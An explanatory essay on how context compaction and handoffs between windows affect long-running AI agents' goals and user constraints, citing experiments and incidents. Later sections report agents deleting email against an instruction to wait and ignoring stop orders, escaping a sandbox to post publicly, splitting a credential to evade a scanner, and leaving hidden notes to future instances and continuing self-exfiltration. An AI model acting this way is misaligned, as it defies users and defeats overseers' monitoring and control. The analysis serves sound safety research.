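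OpenAI tells developers who use its separate compaction endpoint to pass on the whole result, including the encrypted item, unchanged. The current guide doesn't specify which items from the old window the result may retain, but an earlier version did. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the earlier rule, which was to keep all the user's messages verbatim and replace the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item. Under that rule, the library user's first message would have survived.

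The guide is much more exact about settings. If a developer changes the format of the agent's answers partway through a job, automatic compaction repeats the latest setting in plain form after the encrypted item. Tools that the developer added along the way survive inside the item. If the developer triggers compaction by hand, neither carries over unless the developer supplies it again. Software can store these limits in named fields. An instruction such as "Do not change the public interface" has no such field, so it survives only as language, either in a message that the service kept or in the encrypted item.

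Developers also choose when a window ends, which affects how much a summary has to explain. According to GitHub, its coding agent, Copilot CLI, starts compacting in the background when the window is about 80% full, and pauses only if the window reaches about 95% before the summary is ready. Compaction could therefore start halfway through a repair. A sample program from Anthropic leaves the timing to the developer's code, which can compact at natural boundaries, such as after every few support tickets, when there is less unfinished work to describe.

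### Five forms of handoff

| Form | Who writes it | Goal and limits the next window receives | What the agent can check | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose summary | Usually the working model | The model's paraphrase of the job and any limits it included | Claims about the files, but not claims about the deleted conversation | The summary |
| Summary with the user's instructions word for word | The model writes the summary and the harness copies the instructions | The user's exact words and the model's account of progress | The summary against both the instructions and the files | The instructions, and the summary if it is in plain text |
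| Structured file with items marked passed or failed | One session writes the items and later sessions change the marks | The items still to do, and limits only where an item or a separate instruction covers them | Each item, by following its test steps | Every item, every mark and the history of changes |
| Encoded state | The provider's service | Unknown to outsiders, apart from any messages kept in plain text | The files | The plain parts and the agent's later behaviour |
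| Summary by a different model | A model that the developer chooses | The other model's paraphrase | The same as for a free prose summary | The summary and, usually, the prompt behind it |

Real systems combine these forms. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing AI models, can warn the agent before compaction to save what it needs to a memory file. The agent's own model writes the summary by default, but UK AISI's *Compaction* shows how to assign the job to another model, with the small GPT-5-mini as its example.

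In the table, "what the agent can check" depends a lot on how the writer reports a result. If the summary says only "the first 20 checks pass", the agent in window 2 gets a claim without evidence. If it also includes the command that ran the checks and the output, the agent can rerun the command and compare. Anthropic's guidance for Claude Code recommends having the agent show this sort of evidence instead of asserting success, so that people can review sessions they didn't watch. A free prose summary can include such evidence, but the format doesn't require it.

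Keeping the user's messages word for word can still lose some of their meaning. Suppose the library agent offered three ways to convert a module and the user replied "go with the second one, but leave the names alone". If the service keeps only the user's side of the conversation, window 2 gets the reply without the options it refers to. The summary has to describe the second option, so the meaning of the user's words still depends partly on the model's paraphrase.

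#### What the encoded item might contain

It isn't clear what OpenAI's encrypted item holds. The older documentation quoted on the forum describes it as preserving "the model's latent understanding", which could mean internal numerical state or could loosely describe a good summary. According to *reverse engineering / codex cli / context compaction*, an outside analysis of OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, the server decrypts the item into an ordinary text summary, puts a short introduction in front of it and gives both to the model. If that is right, the model in the next window gets much the same thing as it would with a prose summary, and the encryption only keeps outsiders from reading it.

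The difference between encrypted text and numerical state matters more for training than for use, because gradients can flow back through numerical state but not through encrypted text.

Either way, someone who wants to know whether the interface rule survived has to ask the agent. OpenAI's sample code includes a small version of this test, which compacts a conversation about planning a trip to Kyoto and then asks which city the trip is to. A user could ask the agent in window 2 which limits apply to the library job. A wrong answer would be a useful warning, but a right one would show only that the rule was available, and the agent might still ignore it an hour later.

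The new window may contain more than Anthropic's readable summary. On some models, the agent's reasoning is passed along in encrypted blocks, which Anthropic says people inspecting a transcript can't read. Under certain conditions, these blocks can carry over when a developer keeps recent turns word for word. Someone who reads all the legible text in the new window might therefore miss a plan the agent formed just before compaction.

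#### When another model writes the summary

A developer may use a second model just because it is cheaper, but the choice can also help or hurt the work, as the earlier experiment with swapped summarizers showed. The second model can leave out a reason that seemed minor, and it may have less information to start from if it can't read the agent's encrypted reasoning.

A separate summarizer may be safer because an agent that broke the interface rule in window 1 doesn't write the account of what happened, and the summarizer has no earlier decision of its own to defend. But the summarizer still depends on the transcript, so if the agent recorded the violation as a permitted change, the summarizer may repeat that claim without recognizing that it is false.

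Where the harness puts the summary could matter too. LiteLLM is a gateway, software that lets one program use models from several companies. According to LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, the gateway calls a summary model and inserts the result as a *system prefix*. That part of the context usually holds the developer's standing instructions, so an agent might give a mistake there more weight than the same mistake in an ordinary message. This would be easy to test by putting the same summary in each place.

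### "You" or "another LLM"

The published prompts differ on who will read the summary. Anthropic's default prompt treats the next window as the same agent, with the summary providing continuity "so you can continue to make progress towards solving the task". Codex CLI's prompt, according to the outside analysis, calls for "a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", and the text placed before the summary in the next window begins "Another language model started". In both cases, the next window normally runs on the same model as the last one, unless someone has switched models.

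The prompt that aibrahim-oai (2025) added in July 2025 for Codex CLI's first compaction command instead treats the summary's writer as an outside "summarization assistant" who reads a conversation between a user and "a coding-focused AI (Codex)". It refers to the agent's own work in the third person.

Other wording falls in between. A prompt in Anthropic's developer kit, since deprecated, asks for a summary that will let "you (or another instance of yourself)" resume. The sample prompts for the harness that runs successive sessions describe the first session as "the FIRST agent", setting up the work for future coding agents, and a later session as continuing a task it has no memory of.

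A plausible hypothesis is that the wording affects both the writer and the reader. A writer told that another model will take over may explain things it would otherwise leave out, such as why the user wants the interface left alone. A reader told that another model did the work may check it more carefully. But it might also treat the user's rule as an order given to somebody else, and be more likely to drop it.

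Anthropic's experience with evaluators weakly supports the idea that readers check other agents' work more strictly. Agents overrated their own work, and a separate evaluator was easier to make skeptical. But the evaluator was also lenient until the developer rewrote its prompt, which suggests that changing the label alone might do little. Composer's summary for the Doom job addressed "the next assistant" after only a short request to summarize, so the prompt may not fully determine how a model represents its successor.

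A controlled test of the agent that reads the summary would keep the model, the files and the summary fixed, and change only the summary's stated author. The summary would contain one false claim, such as that 20 checks pass when only 18 do. Half the runs would introduce it with "you wrote this summary" and half with "another model wrote this summary", and the experimenter would count how often the agent reran the checks before relying on them. Testing the agent that writes the summary requires a separate experiment, which would change only the summarizing prompt and count how many summaries state the interface rule.

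The prompts also differ in ways that may well matter more than the choice of pronoun. Codex CLI's prompt explicitly lists "constraints, or user preferences", while Anthropic's default covers them only under the general phrase "anything that would be helpful". A direct comparison of the two products would test this difference along with the pronoun.

### The library job as a checklist

Suppose an initializer turns the library job into a file with 40 items, one for each automated check, all initially marked as failed. In window 1, the agent gets 20 of them to pass. In window 2, it opens the file and sees which 20 remain. The file is clear, short and easy to verify, and it shows success as a mark changed from failed to passed.

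Three of the remaining checks keep failing, and the agent finds that they pass if it renames a public function. This doesn't violate the instruction against editing tests. If the rule against changing the public interface isn't in the file or the standing instructions, every check ends up marked "passed", and the agent in the next session has good reason to report that the work is complete.

Adding a 41st item, "the public interface is unchanged", helps less than it might seem to. The other items start as failed because they describe work the agent has to do, but this one would already pass in window 1. An agent that looks for failing items to work on would then have little reason to test it again, even though a later mistake could make it false.

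To protect the rule, the harness would have to repeat the test. At the start, it could save a list of every public name and its inputs. At the end of each window, it could compare the library with that list and change the mark back to "failed" if anything differed. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the list, or it could change it to match the renamed function.

### The library job as a prose summary

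In a prose summary, the danger is less that the agent will chase marks than that the rule will change its meaning. The user wrote an order. The model that summarizes window 1 might write any of these:

- "Do not change the library's public interface."
- "The user is upgrading the library and wants its interface to stay stable."
- "The public interface is unchanged so far."

Only the first is still an order. The second describes what the user wants, and an agent stuck on three checks that keep failing could weigh it against the wish to have everything pass. The third is a progress report that was accurate when window 1 ended, but it includes no instruction for window 2 to keep it accurate. The summary could also omit the rule altogether, and researchers have measured this kind of loss on fixed models.

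Someone skimming for a mention of the interface would find all three sentences acceptable. To protect the user's limits, a reviewer has to check that a prohibition is still written as a prohibition.

A second compaction makes the problem worse because the model is then summarizing a summary. If the first summary turned the order into a preference, the model no longer has the original wording when it writes the second. "Wants its interface to stay stable" can shrink to "stability matters", which leaves out what has to stay stable.

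Copying the user's message avoids this. An early version of compaction in Codex CLI did so. *feat: context compaction*, the code change that introduced it, describes a clean conversation built from all the previous user messages and the summary. A later version appears to keep only recent user messages, up to 20,000 tokens. The library user's rule would normally fit within that limit, but it could be lost if the user later pasted in a few long error logs.

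### Readable files or automatic compaction

Osmani, an engineer who writes about coding agents, estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working agent with a simple version of the file method in an evening, using a short script and a JSON file. He estimates that most of what the large companies sell is the work of making such an agent recoverable, secure and observable. A file also survives a crash, and a developer can give it to a model from another company. If something goes wrong, the Git history shows which session changed an item.

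However, Anthropic notes that resets complicate the harness, use extra tokens and slow down runs. Whoever writes the handoff file also has to know what the next window will need. Mistakes in the file last as long as the correct parts do, so Anthropic told its planner to avoid detailed technical decisions that could cascade into everything built afterwards. A readable file helps only if a person reads it, and on an overnight job the next session will usually read it before anyone does.

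Automatic compaction takes almost no setup. Anthropic's threshold version adds one parameter to requests the developer already sends. Nobody has to design a checklist in advance, which suits jobs whose steps become clear only along the way, such as finding the cause of a rare fault. The agent doesn't have to stop at a tidy point or remember to update a log, and the summarizer receives the whole recent history.

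Its main drawback is that the choice of what to keep is hard to reverse. Anthropic acknowledges that such choices can cause failures because it's hard to know which tokens later turns will need. The event log in its hosted service reduces the damage, but only if something in the summary prompts the agent to look there.

The two methods work together. The successor harness kept the specification and the agreements in files and used compaction to shorten everything else. For the library job, a developer could put the user's first message into every new window unchanged, keep the 40 checks in a file, and leave the remaining history to the summarizer. The developer could also run the comparison of public names at the end of each window. These steps cover the one rule the user stated at the start. The agent still has to recognize any limit that comes up later, such as a customer's program that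 depends on an odd error message, and that limit has to get into the file or the summary.

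## Tests on fixed models: which goals and limits survive a handoff

If an experimenter keeps a model's weights fixed and changes only the handoff, any consistent change in behaviour comes from the context. At a handoff, the agent can *lose* a goal or limit, as when the library summary omits the interface rule. It can *replace* one, as when "move the library to the new version" becomes "make all 40 checks pass". It can also *extend* one past the job, for example by continuing to rewrite modules after the new version works.

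These failures need different tests. To check whether a rule was lost, an experimenter can search the summary for the rule or ask the agent to do something the rule forbids. To check whether a goal was replaced, the experimenter needs a rival goal that calls for visibly different actions. To check whether a goal was extended, the experimenter needs to keep the test running after the goal should have ended.

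### One rule, before and after compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) uses a benchmark called ConstraintRot to test whether rules get lost. Each session starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless work then fills the context, and at the end the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The request includes all the details the agent needs, so a refusal can't be due to missing information. The agent responds with a single simulated tool call, which a program checks for the forbidden effect (here, a recipient outside the permitted domain) without using a language model as a judge.

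Five of the nine tasks use organizational policies, including a $100 spending limit and a rule that all emails must be in English. The other four use safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing personal data and not deleting a production database. Chen ran each task three times per model and condition, so each figure in the table is the percentage of 27 sessions in which the agent broke the policy or norm.

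| Model | Rule never stated | Rule in full context | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never seen it. Chen attributes this to the summary, which makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule. For DeepSeek, though, the difference is only 16 sessions against 10, which could be chance. The evidence for the overall effect is much stronger. In a larger run with five of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

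ConstraintRot also includes sessions in which an outsider plants text to get the rule dropped from the summary, and these produced violations at about the same rate. Across the five models' compacted sessions, with and without such text, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, broke it in 60% of sessions with a summary that omitted it, and obeyed it again when Chen put it back. The missing rule therefore explains the violations better than context length does, at least at this modest length.

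Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for organizational policies and 6 for safety norms, a ratio of 8.3. These increases correspond to about 52 violations in 105 sessions and 5 in 84. With only five safety violations, the exact ratio is very uncertain, but the increase was clearly larger for organizational policies. This doesn't show that summaries keep safety rules more often, because an agent that loses a rule against disclosing personal data may still refuse to disclose it, as its training taught it to. Training doesn't protect the interface rule in the library job in this way, since renaming a function is ordinary work unless someone forbids it.

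Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. With GLM's summaries, all three agents tested broke the rule in 7–13% of sessions. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek itself. Chen concludes that the summarizer causes the failure, not the agent. The summarizer seems to matter a great deal, as it did in the CompactionRL swap, but the 60-point difference between agents given DeepSeek's summaries suggests that the agent matters too.

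Chen deliberately set tight word limits, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for any product. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 lowered the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%. Still, a ready-made summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents, led to violations in 95% of DeepSeek's 20 sessions and 70% of GLM's.

ConstraintRot can detect only the loss of a limit. The last request tells the agent what to do, so the test can't detect whether the agent has taken up a different goal. The session also ends too soon to show whether the agent keeps pursuing a goal after the job is done.

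### Keeping 47 tokens outside the summary

Chen's fix, *Constraint Pinning*, stores the rule separately and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. This takes about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. The agents also completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was left in the full history, so pinning didn't make them overcautious. The fix still worked when Chen pinned 15 irrelevant rules alongside the relevant one.

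When a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and withdrew the rule, agents broke it in 17% of sessions. Labelling the rule as one that conversation can't override only reduced this to 10%. Chen argues that a model can't reliably distinguish a real operator's message from an impostor's when both are text in its context, so a full solution needs a trusted channel outside the context.

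Pinning also needs a rule that the harness can find and quote. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic way to find rules. A small model reads only the user's messages and adds any limit it finds to a list, which the harness attaches to each summary. The list kept 90–95% of the limits. When the agent had to choose whether to obey a limit, it obeyed in 93–96% of cases, up from about 54% with the summary alone. But neither method would catch a limit that the user never stated.

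### Limits in ordinary sessions

To measure the problem without such a list, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different limits into histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries and other shortened contexts kept 17% of them. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of history. The hardest histories joined about 128 separate chats, unlike most real jobs. With 126 limits from real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6%.

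They also tested an agent on an email inbox. A user asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but didn't approve any deletions. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction and deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's instruction to wait. The sessions combined 20 starting points with five wordings of the scripted message, so they aren't 100 independent trials.

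Repeating the limit after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because some summaries had changed the goal as well as dropping the limit, and restating the limit leaves the new goal in place. In one session that Wang and colleagues print, the user wanted suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

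Summaries of real coding sessions did better. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 269 limits and requirements that users had stated in 44 sessions and found that the next summary kept 81%. The losses were uneven:

| What the user specified | Share dropped from the next summary |
|---|---|
| A feature to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
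| What it should leave alone | 36.8% |

The interface rule belongs in the last row. Summaries contradicted only 3 of the 269 items outright, so they seem to omit a limit far more often than they reverse it. However, the count left out each session's main task, so it doesn't include cases where a summary replaced that task.

### Summaries of summaries

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test of repeated compaction, with 20 project constraints scattered through an 88-turn conversation. After one compaction, 91% of the constraints remained, and after three, 46% did. The losses accelerated, since losing 9% of the remaining constraints each round would have left about 75% after three. Chen found a similar build-up in behaviour, with violations reaching 78% after four rounds.

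*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts this acceleration in the agent's task errors, because a mistake in one summary influences the next. It predicts no such growth if the agent can go back to the original information.

Salle and colleagues' results on long benchmarks fit that distinction. In one of these, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no work derived from the original. The first summary was missing an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarizing prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

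Part of that rise may come from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and compacted relatively rarely, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 and compacted much more often at the lowest threshold. So the later points on the curve probably come mostly from the models that drop more rules.

Scores held up much better than the rules did. Starting compaction anywhere between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But when compaction started earliest, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can reread its files after a compaction, but the rules exist only in the context.

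The agents that cheated on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so the rules missing from their summaries don't explain why they cheated. Cheating could even have led them to omit the rules, since an agent already copying the original may have little reason to write "no copying" in its summary.

### Eighty-nine tasks in one session

Semenov and Dorofeev tested structured eviction, which removes finished work from the context but keeps every user message. They had GPT-5.4 work through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one session, with at most 80,000 tokens in context at a time and over 80 million processed in total. Across five runs of the whole sequence, accuracy averaged 68.25%, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session.

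A single session of this kind proves that an agent can work for that long without getting worse. It can't show how often an agent would do so, because the 89 tasks share one context and a single breakdown could spoil all the tasks that follow. Even if five sessions ran without a breakdown, the true breakdown rate could be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The tasks are also unrelated, so a system that forgot everything between them should score just as well. Linked tasks are more informative, and the researchers tried a few in a small case study. In a series of four tasks on the Linux kernel, the agent with ordinary compaction had to search again for details from the first task, while the agent with structured eviction still had them. The second agent later got stuck in a loop and needed a person's help. The researchers ran each agent only once.

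Measuring accuracy reveals a lost goal only if the loss lowers the score. In this design, the agent could also apply an instruction beyond its intended task, because an instruction meant for the third task is still in the context during the fortieth. If that happened, the score would at most reflect one more failed task, without showing why it failed.

### Goals taken over from an earlier history

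Goal-drift experiments test more directly for replacement and extension. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put an agent in charge of a simulated investment fund. Its assigned goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size. An agent that kept pursuing profit after that point had extended a temporary goal. Longer profit phases led to more drift in all four models, though the effect was very small in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents were more likely to keep old high-emission stocks than to buy new ones.

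The agents drifted much less when filler text of the same length replaced the profit phase, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. Arike and colleagues think the agents imitated the pattern of their earlier actions, but they call their evidence only suggestive.

These were 2024 models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer ones, which hardly drifted when outside messages pressed them to abandon a profit goal. The researchers then gave these newer models the full history of a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, that had drifted over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

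The correct goal was in the system prompt the whole time, so the agents adopted a different goal even though they could still see the correct one. A pinned copy probably wouldn't have helped, because they already had one. All the takeovers in this test continued the same history, in which the goal had already drifted. In a second setting, where agents put emergency room patients in order, most models recovered fully.

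Another of their tests kept the same model throughout but changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals when it used extended reasoning, but otherwise kept pursuing profit. This form of extension could matter for long jobs, where a user may revise the goal halfway through. But the change was unannounced, so the agent may have taken its own history as the better guide to what the user wanted.

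In all these takeovers, the new agent received the whole history. A summary might remove the examples that the agent imitates, or turn the drift into an explicit statement of the wrong goal.

### Can deleting history improve behaviour?

If an old history can mislead an agent, deleting it might help. One argument for deletion is that training with it would favour models that write down what their reasoning depends on. A model keeps nothing between calls except the text in its context, and its written reasoning often omits things that influenced its answer. If the harness keeps changing or deleting old text, the model can carry forward only what it states openly, and reasoning that depended on something unstated becomes harder to rebuild. The runs that still succeed, which are then used for training, would tend to be those with more openly stated reasoning.

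In one version of the proposal, the model gets a warning a few turns before each old message is deleted, so that it can restate whatever still matters. Since models also tend to work better with shorter contexts, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt the practice. That would make it a *negative alignment tax*, meaning a safety measure that improves the product. Deletion wouldn't remove bad aims already in the weights, a limitation acknowledged in the proposal.

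Tests on fixed models can't settle its main claim, which is about training. But it also assumes that a model will restate what matters, and the evidence on that is mostly discouraging. In these experiments, the user's openly stated limits often disappeared, even when the prompt requested them. A model under pressure to be brief seems to write down what it needs to continue, which may not include the limits it should respect. However, Wang and colleagues observed that in some real coding sessions the agent repeated a limit while working, which gave the limit a better chance of surviving. A warning before deletion might encourage that habit.

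The promised gain in performance is also uncertain. None of the methods that Salle and colleagues tried beat ordinary summaries. Deleting the agent's earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary is close to what the argument recommends. Doing so lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but had no such effect on Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. Semenov and Dorofeev cut costs by 20–70% compared with letting the context grow, but their system deletes only the agent's own work.

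The drift experiments are the best evidence for deleting old text at a handoff, but they didn't test deletion. To test it, an experimenter could take a trading history in which GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal and give it to the same model in three forms: in full, as a summary, and cut down to the system prompt and current portfolio. If the agent returned to its assigned goal only in the last case, the old text probably caused the drift, and a harness could delete it while keeping the user's limits pinned.

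## Records of long runs in use

In everyday use, nobody changes the handoff while keeping the rest of the run fixed, so a record can show what an agent did after a reset but rarely why. Some records are detailed enough to narrow down the possible explanations.

### A search for an item that wasn't in the game

In spring 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, streamed Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a long role-playing game. The first run took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. The second used a newer version of the model and a fixed harness, and took 406.5 hours.

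According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, the harness replaced the recent history with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the accumulated summaries every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals, headed by a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal. Every 25 turns, a second instance of the model, called Guidance Gemini, read the same context and criticized the play.

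At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. The agent concluded several times that it needed the TEA and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over. Google calls the worst cases of this kind "context poisoning", where false information gets into both the goals and the summary and can take a very long time to undo.

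The model's training may be enough to explain the TEA mistake, even without the summaries. The model had probably read about the remakes, so it could have made the same mistake in any window. For the second run, Zhang prompted the agent to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The agent then avoided several of the earlier hallucinations, which suggests that part of the problem lay outside the handoff. A cleaner test would be to delete every mention of the TEA from the goals and summaries and see whether the agent started looking for it again.

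Imitation may have contributed too. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, though Google calls this observation anecdotal.

Google lists Guidance Gemini, which might have caught the error, among the causes of such fixations. Zhang's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), explains that Guidance Gemini's suggested walkthroughs came from the model's training data and were often wrong. *Research Notes*, an account of three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Pokémon Red, describes a similar critic that ran whenever the harness summarized the context. It sometimes got the agent out of a loop, but occasionally treated a hallucination from the main conversation as fact. A reviewer at the handoff is a weak check if it has the same training as the agent and reads the same text.

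The agent generally acted as though the whole game were one task. After losing to a boss called Misty, it spent over 24 hours training two Pokémon for the rematch, almost certainly across many context summaries. An agent concerned only with its next 100 turns would have had little reason to do that. But the system prompt told it to beat the game, and its goal list presumably mentioned the rematch, so it may just have followed the goals stated in each window.

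In later runs, Zhang let the model write much more of what it carried forward. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model wrote notes, small programs and prompts for specialized helpers while playing Pokémon Yellow Legacy and Pokémon Crystal, and that it finished both games. It was still revising this material late in the Yellow Legacy run, mostly a few parts used for navigation and battles.

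Karten and colleagues then automated the revisions and compared the result with a bare harness on Pokémon Emerald. With Gemini 3 Pro, the self-revising harness reached all the milestones at a median cost of $130, while the bare one reached 98% for $215. With the small Flash-Lite model, the self-revising harness reduced progress from 20% of the milestones to between 3% and 13%. They conclude that a model has to be capable enough to use such a harness properly. Context poisoning could produce the same pattern, since a weaker model would write more mistakes into the text that guides it later.

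### Hurrying toward a limit that wasn't there

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to expect its context window to end, even with plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and gave its wrong estimates very precisely. A reminder at the start of the prompt didn't stop it from finishing early, so Cognition added another at the end.

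Cognition found that the agent behaved normally when the model's 1-million-token window was turned on but use was capped at 200,000 tokens. This is close to the test that would distinguish a habit from a response to the apparent limit, because the model and the usable space stayed the same while the nominal window grew. The result suggests that the agent was reacting to the apparent size of its window, and not just to the length of the text in it. However, Cognition gives no figures for the comparison, and switching to the larger window may have changed other things.

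An agent that rushes before a context reset may be treating the window as its whole task, or it may care about the whole job but not have been told that another window will follow. In the second case rushing makes sense, because a rough finish is better than a half-done job that nobody will continue. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by telling the agent, truthfully, that its work will resume from a handoff. If the agent still cut corners, that would suggest it treats the window as its task.

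Sonnet 4.5 also prepared for later work. Without being asked, it wrote files such as SUMMARY.md for the user and for its own future reference, more often near the end of its window. It sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. An agent working only within its current window would have no reason to do this. Cognition suspects that training taught the model to store its state in files, in which case the notes could be a learned habit that appears whether or not another window is coming.

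The notes were not good enough to replace Cognition's own memory system. When Cognition relied on them alone, the agent performed worse and lacked specific knowledge it needed. Sometimes a note paraphrased the task and left out important details. So even an agent that writes for its successor can accidentally narrow the stated goal, because it has to guess what the successor will need.

### The inbox

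In February 2026 an agent that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running on the open-source platform OpenClaw began deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Her posts, as the programmer Willison (2026) quotes them, don't name the underlying model.

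In her screenshots, Yue asks the agent at 6:00 pm what it is doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she tells it to stop, but it keeps issuing commands. One includes the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She eventually had to shut the agent down on the computer that hosted it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

Compaction is a plausible explanation for the first deletions, particularly since Wang and colleagues produced the same failure in a controlled version of the task. It doesn't explain why the agent didn't stop when Yue ordered it to three times after the compaction. Screenshots of a chat can't show whether the harness held those orders until the running commands finished or the agent read them and carried on.

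A leftover instruction could also have encouraged the deletions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes another user's suggestion that the agent's files contained instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed something. If one remained and the harness loaded it into every window, the agent would still have had it after losing the order to wait, which existed only in the conversation.

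The context window was clearly not this agent's unit of work, since it carried on with the inbox after compaction. But its job changed from suggesting deletions to making them. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent afterwards acknowledged violating Yue's instructions and saved a new rule in its memory against bulk email operations without explicit approval. That rule would also apply to later jobs. It is narrower than the instruction the agent lost, because Yue had told it to take no action at all.

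#### Forgetting without a documented reset

An agent can lose track of an instruction that is still in its context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training for this skill kept a new internal model aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't mention compaction or a reset, so this isn't evidence about handoffs. But it does mean that when an agent forgets something after a long run, the summary isn't necessarily the cause.

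The same model disobeyed a user while working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The user told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted to GitHub. If its context had been reset partway through the task, an observer might well have blamed a lost instruction, although persistence and the conflict between the two instructions are enough to explain what it did.

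OpenAI responded in part by adding a system that monitors the whole run instead of judging each action separately, and can pause the session. In one earlier case, the model had split a login credential into two fragments so that a scanner would not recognize it. If one fragment came before a context reset and the other after it, a monitor that read only the current window could miss the credential.

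### Notes addressed to later instances

Sonnet 4.5's notes were ordinary working files, but the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes a more worrying kind. Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version, wrote there that the model had left "hidden notes to future instances of itself" to undermine its developers' intentions, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces a fuller passage, which adds that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice. The tested version also had a bug that Anthropic says it fixed, according to *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version*.

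This happened in a test, and Apollo's statement doesn't document a full handoff, since it describes the model writing notes but not a later instance reading one and acting on it. Taken at face value, the notes would suggest a unit of work longer than any single job, because they would benefit instances that might be doing something else.

Imitation could explain them without any such goal. Anthropic reports in the same system card, as Willison quotes it, that an early checkpoint sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from published transcripts of the company's research. A model trained on text about an AI scheming against its developers can write what that character would write.

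Anthropic also reports that when Opus 4 believed it had already made a viable start on copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic interprets this as too much deference to the user, who in this case was a past instance of the model. On that reading, the later instance could continue just because it treats the inherited text as an order, even if it has no wish to survive and doesn't share the earlier instance's goal.

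Excessive deference would matter in ordinary work too. If the library agent wrote in a note during its first window that the user had approved a change to the public interface, a deferential agent might make the change in the second window without checking. An observer would see the agent pursue one plan across both windows and might infer a lasting goal, when in the second window it was only following instructions.

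### Why the records are hard to weigh

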